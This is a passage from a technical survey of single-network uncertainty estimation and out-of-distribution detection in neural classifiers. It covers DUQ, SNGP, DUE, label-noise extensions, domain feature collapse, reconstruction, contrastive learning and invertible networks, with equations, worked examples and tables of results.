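DUQ stores a centroid $e_c$ for each class $c$, and a trainable matrix $W_c$ that maps the features $f(x)$ into the space of that centroid. It then computes a radial basis function kernel,

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the dimension of the centroid and $\sigma$ is the length scale, which determines how quickly the kernel falls with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the kernel is 0.61 when the coordinates differ from the centroid's by 0.1 on average (root mean square), 0.14 when they differ by 0.2, and 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value. The uncertainty score is one minus that value, in the notation of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). The separate matrices let each class ignore features that are irrelevant to it without forcing the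 whole network to discard them.

The training loss treats every class as its own yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\,\big],$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, but the kernel values need not, so all of them can be near zero for an input that fits no class. For the correct class, $-\log K_c$ is just the squared distance divided by $2n\sigma^2$. A badly misplaced example therefore gets a strong pull towards its centroid. Researchers had tried RBF output layers on convolutional networks in the 1990s and abandoned them, partly because the gradients became too small to learn from.

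The other old difficulty was unstable centroids. DUQ sets each centroid to a running mean of the mapped features of its class. After each minibatch (the small group of examples used for one training step), it updates a running count and a running sum,

$$n_c \leftarrow \gamma n_c + (1-\gamma)\,N_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i} W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = m_c/n_c,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of examples of class $c$ in the minibatch and the sum runs over those examples. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the centroid reflects roughly the last thousand minibatches and moves slowly. Even so, the loss keeps pushing features away from the wrong centroids, and the centroids follow their features outwards without settling. Van Amersfoort and colleagues stopped this drift by penalizing large network weights.

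DUQ needs a gradient penalty as well, and the experiments from 2020 show when it matters. On FashionMNIST, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.843 for a softmax network and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. Without the penalty it still reached 0.948, so the centroid layer accounts for nearly all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of the SVHN dataset as unfamiliar images, the results were different:

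| Method (CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 2020) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.861 |
| Softmax network | 0.906 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.933 |

On CIFAR-10, the centroid layer alone did worse than softmax. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within each class vary so much that training pushes the network harder to collapse them onto the centroid. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised the training time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds. Five softmax networks need 105 seconds, so DUQ saves computation over the ensemble only at prediction time.

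They chose the strength of the penalty on CIFAR-10 without using any unfamiliar images, by picking the value for which the score best separated correct from wrong predictions on held-out familiar images. That value also worked well for detecting SVHN. This matters because the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet after deployment aren't available when the penalty is chosen.

DUQ's score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. An input can be far from all centroids because it is unfamiliar, or because it is ambiguous and falls between two classes. *probly* therefore treats the score as a measure of total uncertainty.

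DUQ becomes hard to train with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50 did not at first converge to a reasonable model. Replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalization and starting from a pretrained network solved this, and careful tuning later allowed the whole model to be trained together. Results on CIFAR-100 were still erratic, with an AUROC of 0.887 ± 0.063 for SVHN, against 0.896 ± 0.016 for DDU. Liu and colleagues left DUQ out of their ImageNet comparison because it constrained the network too much and lowered accuracy.

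The size of the matrices $W_c$ is another obstacle. With 512-dimensional centroids (the default in *probly*) and the 2048 features of a ResNet-50, each class needs about a million weights. ImageNet's thousand classes would need a billion, roughly forty times as many as the ResNet-50 itself.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process on the features

A Gaussian process (GP) treats the unknown function from features to logits as random. Its prior gives each logit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the prior covariance between a logit's values at two feature vectors $h$ and $h'$ is $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$. Training data reduce the variance at nearby points. Far from all training data, the covariance with the training points is close to 0, so the data have little effect and the variance stays near 1.

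Exact computation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 that matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP avoids the inversion with random Fourier features. It draws a matrix $W$ from a standard Gaussian and offsets $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, keeps both fixed, and turns the features into $D$ random waves:

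$$\varphi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The inner product $\varphi(h)\cdot\varphi(h')$ approximates the covariance. This follows from the identity $2\cos A\cos B = \cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B)$. The random offsets cancel in the first term, whose average over the Gaussian entries of $W$ is exactly $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$. In the second term, the offsets remain and make it average to zero over the waves. With $D=1024$, the value used for images, the typical error for distant points is about 0.03.

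Each logit is now a linear function, $\varphi(h)\cdot\beta_k$, and the only unknowns in the output layer are the $D$ weights in $\beta_k$. SNGP trains these weights together with the rest of the network by ordinary gradient descent. It then applies a Laplace approximation, which represents the remaining uncertainty about the weights as a Gaussian centred on their trained values. The inverse of its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ is

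$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top,$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the wave vector of training example $i$ and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives it for class $k$. A single pass over the data in the last epoch is enough to compute the sum. For a new input $x$ with wave vector $\varphi$, the variance of logit $k$ is $\varphi^\top\Sigma_k\varphi$.

This variance is lower for inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose 100 training examples all have the same wave vector, of length 1, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. Each example adds 0.25 to the sum in that direction, so another input with the same vector has a variance of $1/(1+25)\approx 0.04$. The examples add nothing in perpendicular directions, so an input with a perpendicular wave vector of length 1 has a variance of 1.

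If the network had instead given the 100 examples a probability of 0.99, each would add only 0.0099, and the variance near them would be 0.50. The variance therefore depends on how confidently the network fits its training data as well as on distance.

SNGP also applies spectral normalization to the layers below its output layer. In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks.

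### From logits and variances to a score

One way to use the variance is to draw several sets of logits from their Gaussian distribution and average the softmax probabilities. This is cheap because only the last step has to be repeated, and Liu and colleagues drew ten samples in 2020. In 2022 they used a mean-field approximation, which replaces the sampling with a formula that shrinks each logit $g_k$:

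$$g_k \;\to\; \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}.$$

With ten classes, one logit of 5 and nine of 0 give a confidence of 0.94. A variance of 1 shrinks the top logit to 4.24 and the confidence to 0.88, which is still high. A variance of 25 would lower the confidence to 0.34. The correction therefore depends on the overall scale of the variance, which Liu and colleagues fit on held-out familiar data. They warn against estimating it from the training set, because a large network overfits that data.

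For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the 2020 experiments used the Dempster–Shafer score,

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k}}.$$

With one logit of 5 and nine of 0, the exponentials sum to $148.4+9=157.4$ and the score is $10/167.4=0.06$. With all ten logits at 0, the score is $10/20=0.5$. Since a GP's mean returns to zero away from the data, SNGP should give a very unfamiliar input a score near 0.5.

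Unlike softmax confidence, the Dempster–Shafer score depends on the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit in the example leaves the softmax confidence at 0.94 but lowers the score from 0.06 to 0.0004. But the score measures ambiguity poorly. With two logits of 5 and eight of 0, the top two classes are tied, yet the score falls from 0.06 to 0.03.

### What the SNGP experiments found

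In the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10, SNGP detected SVHN images better than an ensemble of ten networks. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.990 for SNGP, 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.781 for the plain network. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on what share of the test images are unfamiliar. SNGP's accuracy was 95.9%, practically the same as the plain network's 96.0%.

The 2022 version tested the components separately and reported AUROC. For the image datasets, the score was the largest softmax probability. The last column of the table comes from CLINC, a dataset of chatbot requests, where a BERT language model had to recognize requests that fit none of 150 known services.

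| Output layer and features | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| Ordinary layer, spectral normalization | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 |
| GP layer | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 |
| GP layer, spectral normalization (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.964 |

Spectral normalization without a distance-aware output layer made no difference on images, as expected from the argument at the start of this section. The GP layer helped on all three datasets. Adding spectral normalization to the GP layer changed the image results by less than the variation between runs, and seems to have helped only on text. Even there, Liu and colleagues normalized just one layer of the language model because they thought its pretrained features already preserved distances well enough.

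The choice of score mattered at least as much as the choice of layer. On CIFAR-10, the GP layer and spectral normalization together raised the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.960, and then switching to the Dempster–Shafer score raised it further to 0.984.

On ImageNet, SNGP lowered the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.013 with almost no loss of accuracy. The GP layer alone reached 0.017.

Gillis and Trappenberg point out that none of these single-network methods represents multi-modal epistemic uncertainty, where several quite different explanations fit the data. SNGP's Laplace approximation describes only small variations around one trained solution. Training an ensemble of SNGP networks addresses this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.099 for one SNGP and 0.092 for an ordinary ensemble.

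### DUE: inducing points

DUE also uses a GP but approximates it differently. It summarizes the training set with a small number of inducing points, which are artificial feature vectors adjusted during training to best represent the data. With $m$ inducing points and $N$ training examples, computation grows with $m^2N$ instead of $N^3$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues initialized the inducing points at the centres of clusters in the features and needed only ten for CIFAR-10, where the network ran just 3% slower than a softmax model.

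They object to random Fourier features because the uncertainty can disappear as the dataset grows. The output layer has only $D$ weights per class, and enough data will determine all of them. The model's predictions are then nearly certain everywhere, even where there is no data. In a one-dimensional example with a thousand training points, SNGP was uncertain in the gap between two groups of points, but with a million its uncertainty there was as small as on the data. DUE's uncertainty stayed about the same as the dataset grew.

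Liu and colleagues answered with an example where the predicted mean of an inducing-point GP should have returned to zero away from the data but instead depended on where the inducing points were. They do not claim that SNGP is better in general, and note that newer inducing-point methods may fix the problem. Both objections rest on one-dimensional examples, so they show that each failure can occur, but not how often it does in large image networks. Liu and colleagues also consider DUE too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet.

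The work on DUE also explains why a GP layer can make feature collapse worse. The usual training objective for a GP contains a complexity penalty, $\log|K+\sigma^2 I|$, where $K$ holds the covariances between training points, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the bars denote the determinant. For two points with covariance $k$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2-k^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, the penalty is 0.19 when the points are far apart ($k=0$) and $-1.56$ when their features coincide ($k=1$). Merging features therefore lowers the loss even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

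To show the effect of constraining the network, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two earlier GP methods on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN. With an unconstrained network, their AUROCs were 0.498 (chance level) and 0.876. With residual connections and spectral normalization, they were 0.959 and 0.958, where the second constrained method is DUE. But the unconstrained network was a VGG-19 and the constrained one a Wide ResNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture.

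DUE also works for regression, which DUQ's binary cross-entropy loss does not allow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used DUE to predict the effects of medical treatments and to defer uncertain cases to an expert. They report that it outperformed the other methods they tried.

### Adding label noise

The GP variance describes what the model does not know, but some familiar inputs have unreliable labels. ImageNet has about 100 breeds of dog, for instance, and people who label the photographs often confuse them. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, extended SNGP to cover this aleatoric uncertainty. Their heteroscedastic SNGP (heteroscedastic means that the noise level varies with the input) adds noise to the GP logits:

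$$u = f(x) + d(x)\odot\epsilon + V(x)\,\epsilon'.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of logits from the GP, $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are standard Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector $d(x)$ gives each class its own noise, while the matrix $V(x)$ adds noise shared by several classes, such as breeds that look alike. The network computes both from its features. The final prediction averages the softmax of $u$ over many random draws. Most of the uncertainty should come from the variance of $f$ far from the data and from label noise near it.

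Fortuin and colleagues found that only the two-stage design, which applies the GP first and then adds label noise, reliably separated the two kinds of uncertainty. In the other designs, the part of the network that models label noise accounted for so much of the uncertainty that little was left for the GP.

The extension was more accurate than SNGP but less well calibrated. On ImageNet, it reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for SNGP and 77.1% for a model with label noise alone. On corrupted ImageNet images, it was the most accurate of the three, at 42.8%, compared with 42.0% for SNGP and 42.4% for the label-noise model. Its calibration error was 0.033 on clean images and 0.085 on corrupted ones, compared with 0.014 and 0.046 for SNGP.

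For CIFAR-100, Fortuin and colleagues describe its detection of unfamiliar images as on par with the best models, but all five models they compared had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.53, which is about chance. On one of the same dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.798 with SNGP, while Fortuin and colleagues obtained 0.493. The two evaluations must differ importantly, so Fortuin and colleagues' results are not evidence that adding label noise preserves SNGP's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

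*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) applies a version of this model to predicting the dynamic aperture of a particle accelerator, the range of starting positions from which particles keep circulating without being lost. It uses the same sum of a GP term and two noise terms, but learns the additional parameters, including the variance of the priors, during training through an empirical Bayes procedure. This avoids the separate search on held-out data that Liu and colleagues used to choose settings. It may also have the problem they warned about, because a variance fitted alongside the network can be too small if the network overfits.

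## Keeping information: reconstruction, contrastive learning and invertible networks

Unlike the methods described so far, informative representations do not depend on a distance between inputs. Postels and colleagues distinguish four ways to obtain them: reconstructing the input, telling individual images apart, using an invertible network, and using an entropy term that PostNet gets from its density model.

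### Mutual information as a training aim

The mutual information between an input $X$ and its features $Z$ is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z),$$

where the entropy $H(X)$ measures the uncertainty about the input and $H(X\mid Z)$ measures what remains of it once the features are known. With ten equally common classes, features that reveal the class and nothing else carry $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats. Features that identify each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry $\log 50{,}000 = 10.8$ nats about which image they came from.

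When a deterministic network maps continuous inputs one-to-one to features, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits and the map preserves them all. Maximizing $I(X;Z)$ therefore gives no reason to prefer one such network over another. Adding noise shows how the infinity arises. If $x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the feature is $x$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mutual information is $\tfrac12\log(1+1/\sigma^2)$, which is 2.31 nats for $\sigma=0.1$ and 4.61 nats for $\sigma=0.01$, and grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

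The collapsed feature $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ from the toy problem also has infinite mutual information with the input, because it determines $x_1$ exactly. Maximizing mutual information would therefore not favor $(x_1,x_2)$ over $x_1$ alone. If we add noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to every feature, $x_1$ carries 2.31 nats and the pair carries 4.62. But mutual information then depends on the scale of the features, and so on distances in feature space. For example, $(x_1, x_2/10)$ carries only 2.65 nats.

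Mutual information is finite for digital images because they are discrete. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3072 numbers of 8 bits each, so its entropy is at most 24,576 bits. Any map that gives different images different features preserves all of this information, however close together the features are. In practice, claims about mutual information must therefore concern noisy features, discrete data or a bound.

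### Why supervised training discards information

A linear example in *Beyond the Class Subspace* shows the mechanism. The input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is a nuisance unrelated to the label. The network computes features $Ax$ and a linear prediction from them, and training minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on the squared size of all weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best $A$ has no such part. Shifting an input perpendicular to $a$ then leaves its features unchanged. (This requires the nuisance in those directions to be unrelated to the nuisance along $a$. Otherwise the network could use one to cancel the other.)

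The weight penalty is essential here because, without it, the features could include the irrelevant directions and the output layer could ignore them without increasing the loss. Other aspects of training also push deep networks to discard such information. Training on randomly cropped and recoloured images teaches a network to ignore style, and the classification loss provides no gradient along feature directions that the output layer does not use.

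Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turned this idea into a theorem about single-domain data, where all training images share a setting, such as chest X-rays or satellite photographs. They divide the input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label during training, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the setting, and assume that the two are independent. They also assume that training minimizes the information bottleneck loss,

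$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

which penalizes all information in the features $z$ and rewards information about the label. Under these assumptions, the best representation that keeps all label information has $I(x_d;z)=0$.

If a representation carries some information about $x_d$, it can be replaced with one that computes $z$ from the true $x_y$ and a randomly drawn $x_d$. This preserves $I(z;y)$ and the relation between $z$ and the class features, but lowers $I(x;z)$ by at least $I(x_d;z)$, so the original representation was not optimal. Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with Barney, a purple cartoon character that a classifier might label a dinosaur because colour did not help distinguish the training classes.

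The theorem does not support their claim that the optimization itself makes this collapse inevitable, whatever the architecture or settings. Ordinary classification losses contain no $I(x;z)$ term, and that term is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Weight penalties may push towards compression, but nobody has shown that they enforce this particular loss of information.

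The theorem also concerns mutual information on the training data. If $x_d$ is 0 for every training image, every representation has zero mutual information with it, even $z=(x_y,\,100\,x_d)$, which would change greatly on an image with $x_d=1$. The theorem therefore does not establish how features respond to domains absent from training, and detecting those domains depends on that response.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial collapse with Fano's inequality, which relates a detector's error rate to the information available to it. For an equal mixture of images from inside and outside the domain, features can carry at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats about the domain. If a detector errs on 5% of images, its features must carry at least 0.49 nats, but if it errs on 40%, the inequality guarantees only 0.02. Poor detection therefore does not show that the information is missing, as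 Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that they did not measure mutual information directly.

### Tests on single-domain data

The experiments used 11 image datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. Yang and colleagues trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested on images from the remaining classes and from other domains, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. They repeated this with five choices of held-out classes.

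Their remedy is a domain filter, which uses DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a wide variety of images. The filter computes the distance from a new image's DINOv2 features to those of its nearest neighbours among the training images, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold set so that 99% of training images pass. Images that pass go to a second detector, which uses the trained classifier's features.

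The table shows false alarm rates for a ResNet-50, averaged over ten datasets. The rate is the share of familiar images that a score wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Mahalanobis distance is the distance to a class mean, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction.

| Detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
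| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2 features only, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 60.0% | 11.8% |

The filter works well on inputs from other domains but makes little difference on held-out classes, which pass it because they look like the training data. DINOv2 features alone distinguish domains almost perfectly but separate the classes within a domain poorly, which is the opposite of the classifier's weakness.

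The top three rows use the same trained networks, so their differences cannot come from what the features contain. On colon tissue, softmax confidence had a false alarm rate of 53.0% for other domains, while Mahalanobis distance had 12.5%. The features evidently still contained much of the domain information, but softmax confidence reflected it poorly. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, also suggests that the collapse is partial. On the six datasets with the most compressed features, the features of unfamiliar images still extended further outside the main class directions than those of familiar images in 28 of 30 splits.

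Yang and colleagues argue that the failure also affects closely related domains, citing a 41.0% false alarm rate when the colon tissue classifier had to reject chest X-rays. That rate is for ReAct, a score that clips large activations. Plain softmax confidence had a rate of only 3.3% on the same test, so the example is weak evidence of missing information.

Yang and colleagues left the rock photographs out of their averages as an outlier. On these images, the filter reduced the nearest-neighbour false alarm rate for other domains only from 61.8% to 52.5%, because odd training images, such as one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold too high. Letting 98% of training images pass instead of 99% lowered the rate to 27.9%. The classifier's own results are harder to explain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that networks trained on rocks keep most of their feature variation within classes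 and show little collapse. Yet they were among the worst at detecting other domains, so keeping variation evidently does not ensure that a distance score can use it.

The filter needs a second network at prediction time, which loses the main advantage of a single-pass method. *Beyond the Class Subspace* moves the extra work into training. For each training image, it removes from the DINOv2 features the directions that separate the class averages. A small extra output head learns to predict the remainder from the classifier's own features, while the classifier also learns its usual task. Only the classifier is kept after training.

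Across eight datasets, this lowered the ResNet-50's false alarm rate with Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains, and from 70.1% to 59.1% for held-out classes. On colon tissue, the effective number of directions in which the features varied rose from 5.2 to 12.1. The benefit almost disappeared when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, where the rate for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The method is heuristic, since the classifier learns to imitate DINOv2 only on images from its own domain and may not do so on others.

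### Reconstructing the input

MIR obtains its extra information from the input itself. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, attached a decoder $D$ to a chosen layer with features $z$ and trained it together with the classifier, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(x, D(z)\big).$$

The last term is the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The decoder mirrors the layers that produced $z$, so it adds considerable computation to training. It isn't needed for prediction, and the uncertainty score comes from a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features.

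A low reconstruction error does guarantee some information. If one coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1 and a decoder recovers it with mean squared error $m<1$, the features carry at least $\tfrac12\log(1/m)$ nats about it. In the toy problem, features that ignore $x_2$ give $m=1$ and a bound of 0, while an error of 0.01 guarantees at least 2.3 nats about $x_2$. A large error is inconclusive, because the decoder may be too weak to recover information that the features contain.

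Squared pixel error is also a poor guide to which information matters. An object of $3\times3$ pixels covers less than 1% of a $32\times32$ image, so a network with limited feature capacity can achieve a lower error by encoding the background accurately and blurring the object. A low average error is then little help in detecting images that are unfamiliar because of the object.

The guarantee also covers only the training distribution. For example, a network with three colour channels, trained on grey images whose channels are always equal, can reconstruct them perfectly from features that encode only the average of the channels. The reconstruction loss on the training data is then zero, but a brightly coloured image gets the same features as a grey image with the same channel averages.

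Postels and colleagues tested MIR on two networks. The first was a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, with clothing as the unfamiliar images. The second was a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, with photographs of objects and animals as the unfamiliar images. For the ResNet, they used an intermediate layer because the final one had only ten units, too few to reconstruct an image. In both cases, AUROC rose with $\lambda$ and with reconstruction quality, and a small $\lambda$ was enough to improve detection without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

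Choosing $\lambda$ is harder than these results suggest. Postels and colleagues also rotated the digits step by step and added increasing noise to the house numbers. Networks with different values of $\lambda$ lost accuracy at the same rate, but their uncertainty rose at very different rates. Without the decoder, uncertainty behaved roughly like that of Monte Carlo dropout, and with a large $\lambda$ more like that of a deep ensemble. Because the classifiers were equally accurate throughout, we can't use accuracy to decide which uncertainty curve is right. Postels and colleagues call the method a simple heuristic, and note that tuning it for OOD detection can make the score less useful near the training data.

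They also found that informative features can be obtained without extra training. A layer of a deterministic network cannot add information about a discrete input, so the early layers of an ordinary classifier retain at least as much as the late ones. For the network trained on digits, a density model detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.811 when fitted to layer 10 and 0.975 when fitted to layer 1. But for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer gave an AUROC of 0.042 on SVHN, compared with 0.736 for the last. Although the early features contained more information, the density model nearly always ranked a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image.

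### Telling individual images apart

Contrastive learning replaces reconstruction with a recognition task. It creates two views of each image through random augmentations, such as cropping, changing colours, blurring and flipping. The network must then recognize which view came from the same image, among views of $k$ other images. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the features of the two matching views, scaled to length 1, and let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be those of the other images. The objective, known as InfoNCE, is to maximize

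$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}}{\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}\Big)}\right],$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the objective distinguishes similar features. If the network gives every image the same features, the fraction is 1 and $J=0$. Now suppose that $k=255$ and $\tau=0.1$, that matching views have identical features, and that features of different images are perpendicular. The exponentials are 22,026 for the match and 1 for each of the others, which gives $J=5.53$.

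$J$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between $z$ and $z'$. The two views are related only through the original image, so neither can contain more information about the other than about that image. $J$ is therefore also a lower bound on $I(x;z)$, where $z$ comes from an augmented version of $x$.

The bound $J$ is at most $\log(k+1)$, because the numerator is one of the $k+1$ positive terms in the sum below it and the fraction therefore cannot exceed $k+1$. With 256 images the maximum is 5.55 nats, which the example nearly reaches, and with 4096 it is 8.32. Doubling the number of images adds only 0.69. Once the network can reliably pick the right image out of the minibatch, further detail in the features barely increases $J$. Contrastive learning raises a lower bound on mutual information that cannot exceed $\log(k+1)$, however much information the input contains. Postels and colleagues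 therefore overstate what it does when they describe it as provably maximizing mutual information with the data.

Using more images raises the ceiling but takes more memory. *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (Wu and Goodman, 2020) follows SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, in using the rest of each minibatch as the other images. This avoids computing extra features, but it works best with large minibatches.

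The augmentations determine what the network discards. If they change colours at random, colour no longer helps to match two views, and features that don't depend on it make matching views more similar. In the toy problem, if an augmentation replaced $x_2$ with a new random value, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ would be an excellent feature, and $(1,1000)$ would again be mapped to the same point as $(1,0)$. Contrastive training therefore protects only information that the augmentations leave intact and that helps distinguish the training images.

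The supervised version of *CSI* (2020) labels each image with both its class and the transformation applied to it, so the network has to encode transformations that it would otherwise learn to ignore. With ten classes and four rotations, it would learn to separate 40 groups. Someone must still decide which transformations to treat this way, and the choice depends on the application. Yang and colleagues note that orientation can be irrelevant in natural photographs but diagnostically important in medical images.

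Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regularized a classifier with contrastive learning, both before and during its training on labels. Their method, DCU, computes its score from a Gaussian mixture. They report that it significantly improved detection on several common benchmarks without requiring any examples labelled as OOD.

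The advantage of contrastive learning depends on the datasets. *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022) reproduced SimCLR's lead when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 unfamiliar, but an ordinary classification loss did best when the roles were reversed. Several combinations of training method, distance and clustering often performed about equally well, so it is difficult to attribute a particular result to contrastive training.

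A supervised variant of contrastive learning treats all images of a class as matching, so training no longer rewards telling individual images apart. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way and obtained a nearest-neighbour false alarm rate of 32.9% for other domains, compared with 25.8% for ordinary training. They cite this as evidence that auxiliary losses don't prevent domain collapse. But the contrastive network started from random weights and the ordinary one from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the difference may come from the pretraining. The result also provides little evidence about contrasting individual images, which is a different task.

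Wu and Goodman also point out that, because the features all have length 1, spreading them evenly over a sphere best serves the objective. If training achieved this perfectly, the feature density would be uniform over the sphere and a density score would be useless.

A separate network therefore assigns a variance to each feature vector and leaves the vector unchanged. During training, this network combines the features of several images into an average weighted by inverse variance. For example, two features with values 0 and 1 and variances 1 and 9 have an average of 0.1. The objective rewards agreement between the averages of two groups of training images, so the network learns to give unusual images high variance and thus little weight. Each group needs at least two images, because the variance has no effect on the average when there is only one.

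Wu and Goodman tested whether this variance distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.883 for Gaussian noise but only 0.664 for changes in brightness, which fits the idea that training with colour changes makes a network insensitive to them. But augmentations can explain only part of the pattern, because the variance detected defocus blur well (0.814) even though blurring is also a common augmentation, and it did no better on JPEG compression than on brightness.

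### Invertible networks

An invertible network preserves information by design, using layers whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs. The usual building block is the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two halves $a$ and $b$, copies $a$, and transforms $b$:

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b\odot e^{s(a)} + t(a).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. The inverse is $b = (b'-t(a'))\odot e^{-s(a')}$, which doesn't require inverting $s$ or $t$. For example, if $b=3$, $e^{s(a)}=2$ and $t(a)=1$, the output is $b'=7$, and the inverse gives $(7-1)/2=3$. Later layers transform the half that earlier layers copied.

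An invertible network gives any two different inputs, such as $(1,0)$ and $(1,1000)$, different features, whatever its weights and even outside the training data. No loss can make it merge two inputs, so the collapse described by Yang and colleagues does depend on the architecture. Invertibility need not reduce accuracy much. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) cites an invertible ResNet with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary one.

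Invertibility does not guarantee any minimum distance between features. A coupling layer with $s=-17$ shrinks a difference of 1000 between two inputs to about 0.00004. A distance score would be practically the same for both, even though their features differ.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, combined a classifier with a density model in one invertible network $f$. A linear model predicts the label from the features $f(x)$, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the input:

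$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the density of the features under a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses volume around $x$. A determinant normally takes a lot of computation, but for a coupling layer its logarithm is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. A single pass therefore gives both the prediction and the exact density under the model.

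Training maximizes $\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\log p(x)$. The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because an image has far more dimensions than a label. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3072 numbers contributes 3 bits to $-\log p(x)$, the total is about 6,400 nats, whereas $-\log p(y\mid x)$ is only 2.3 nats for uniform guessing among ten classes. With $\lambda=1$, the density term therefore dominates training. *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (2021) compared weights of 0, $1/D$ and 1 on CIFAR-10, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions. With a weight of 1, neither accuracy nor density had fully converged after 400 epochs.

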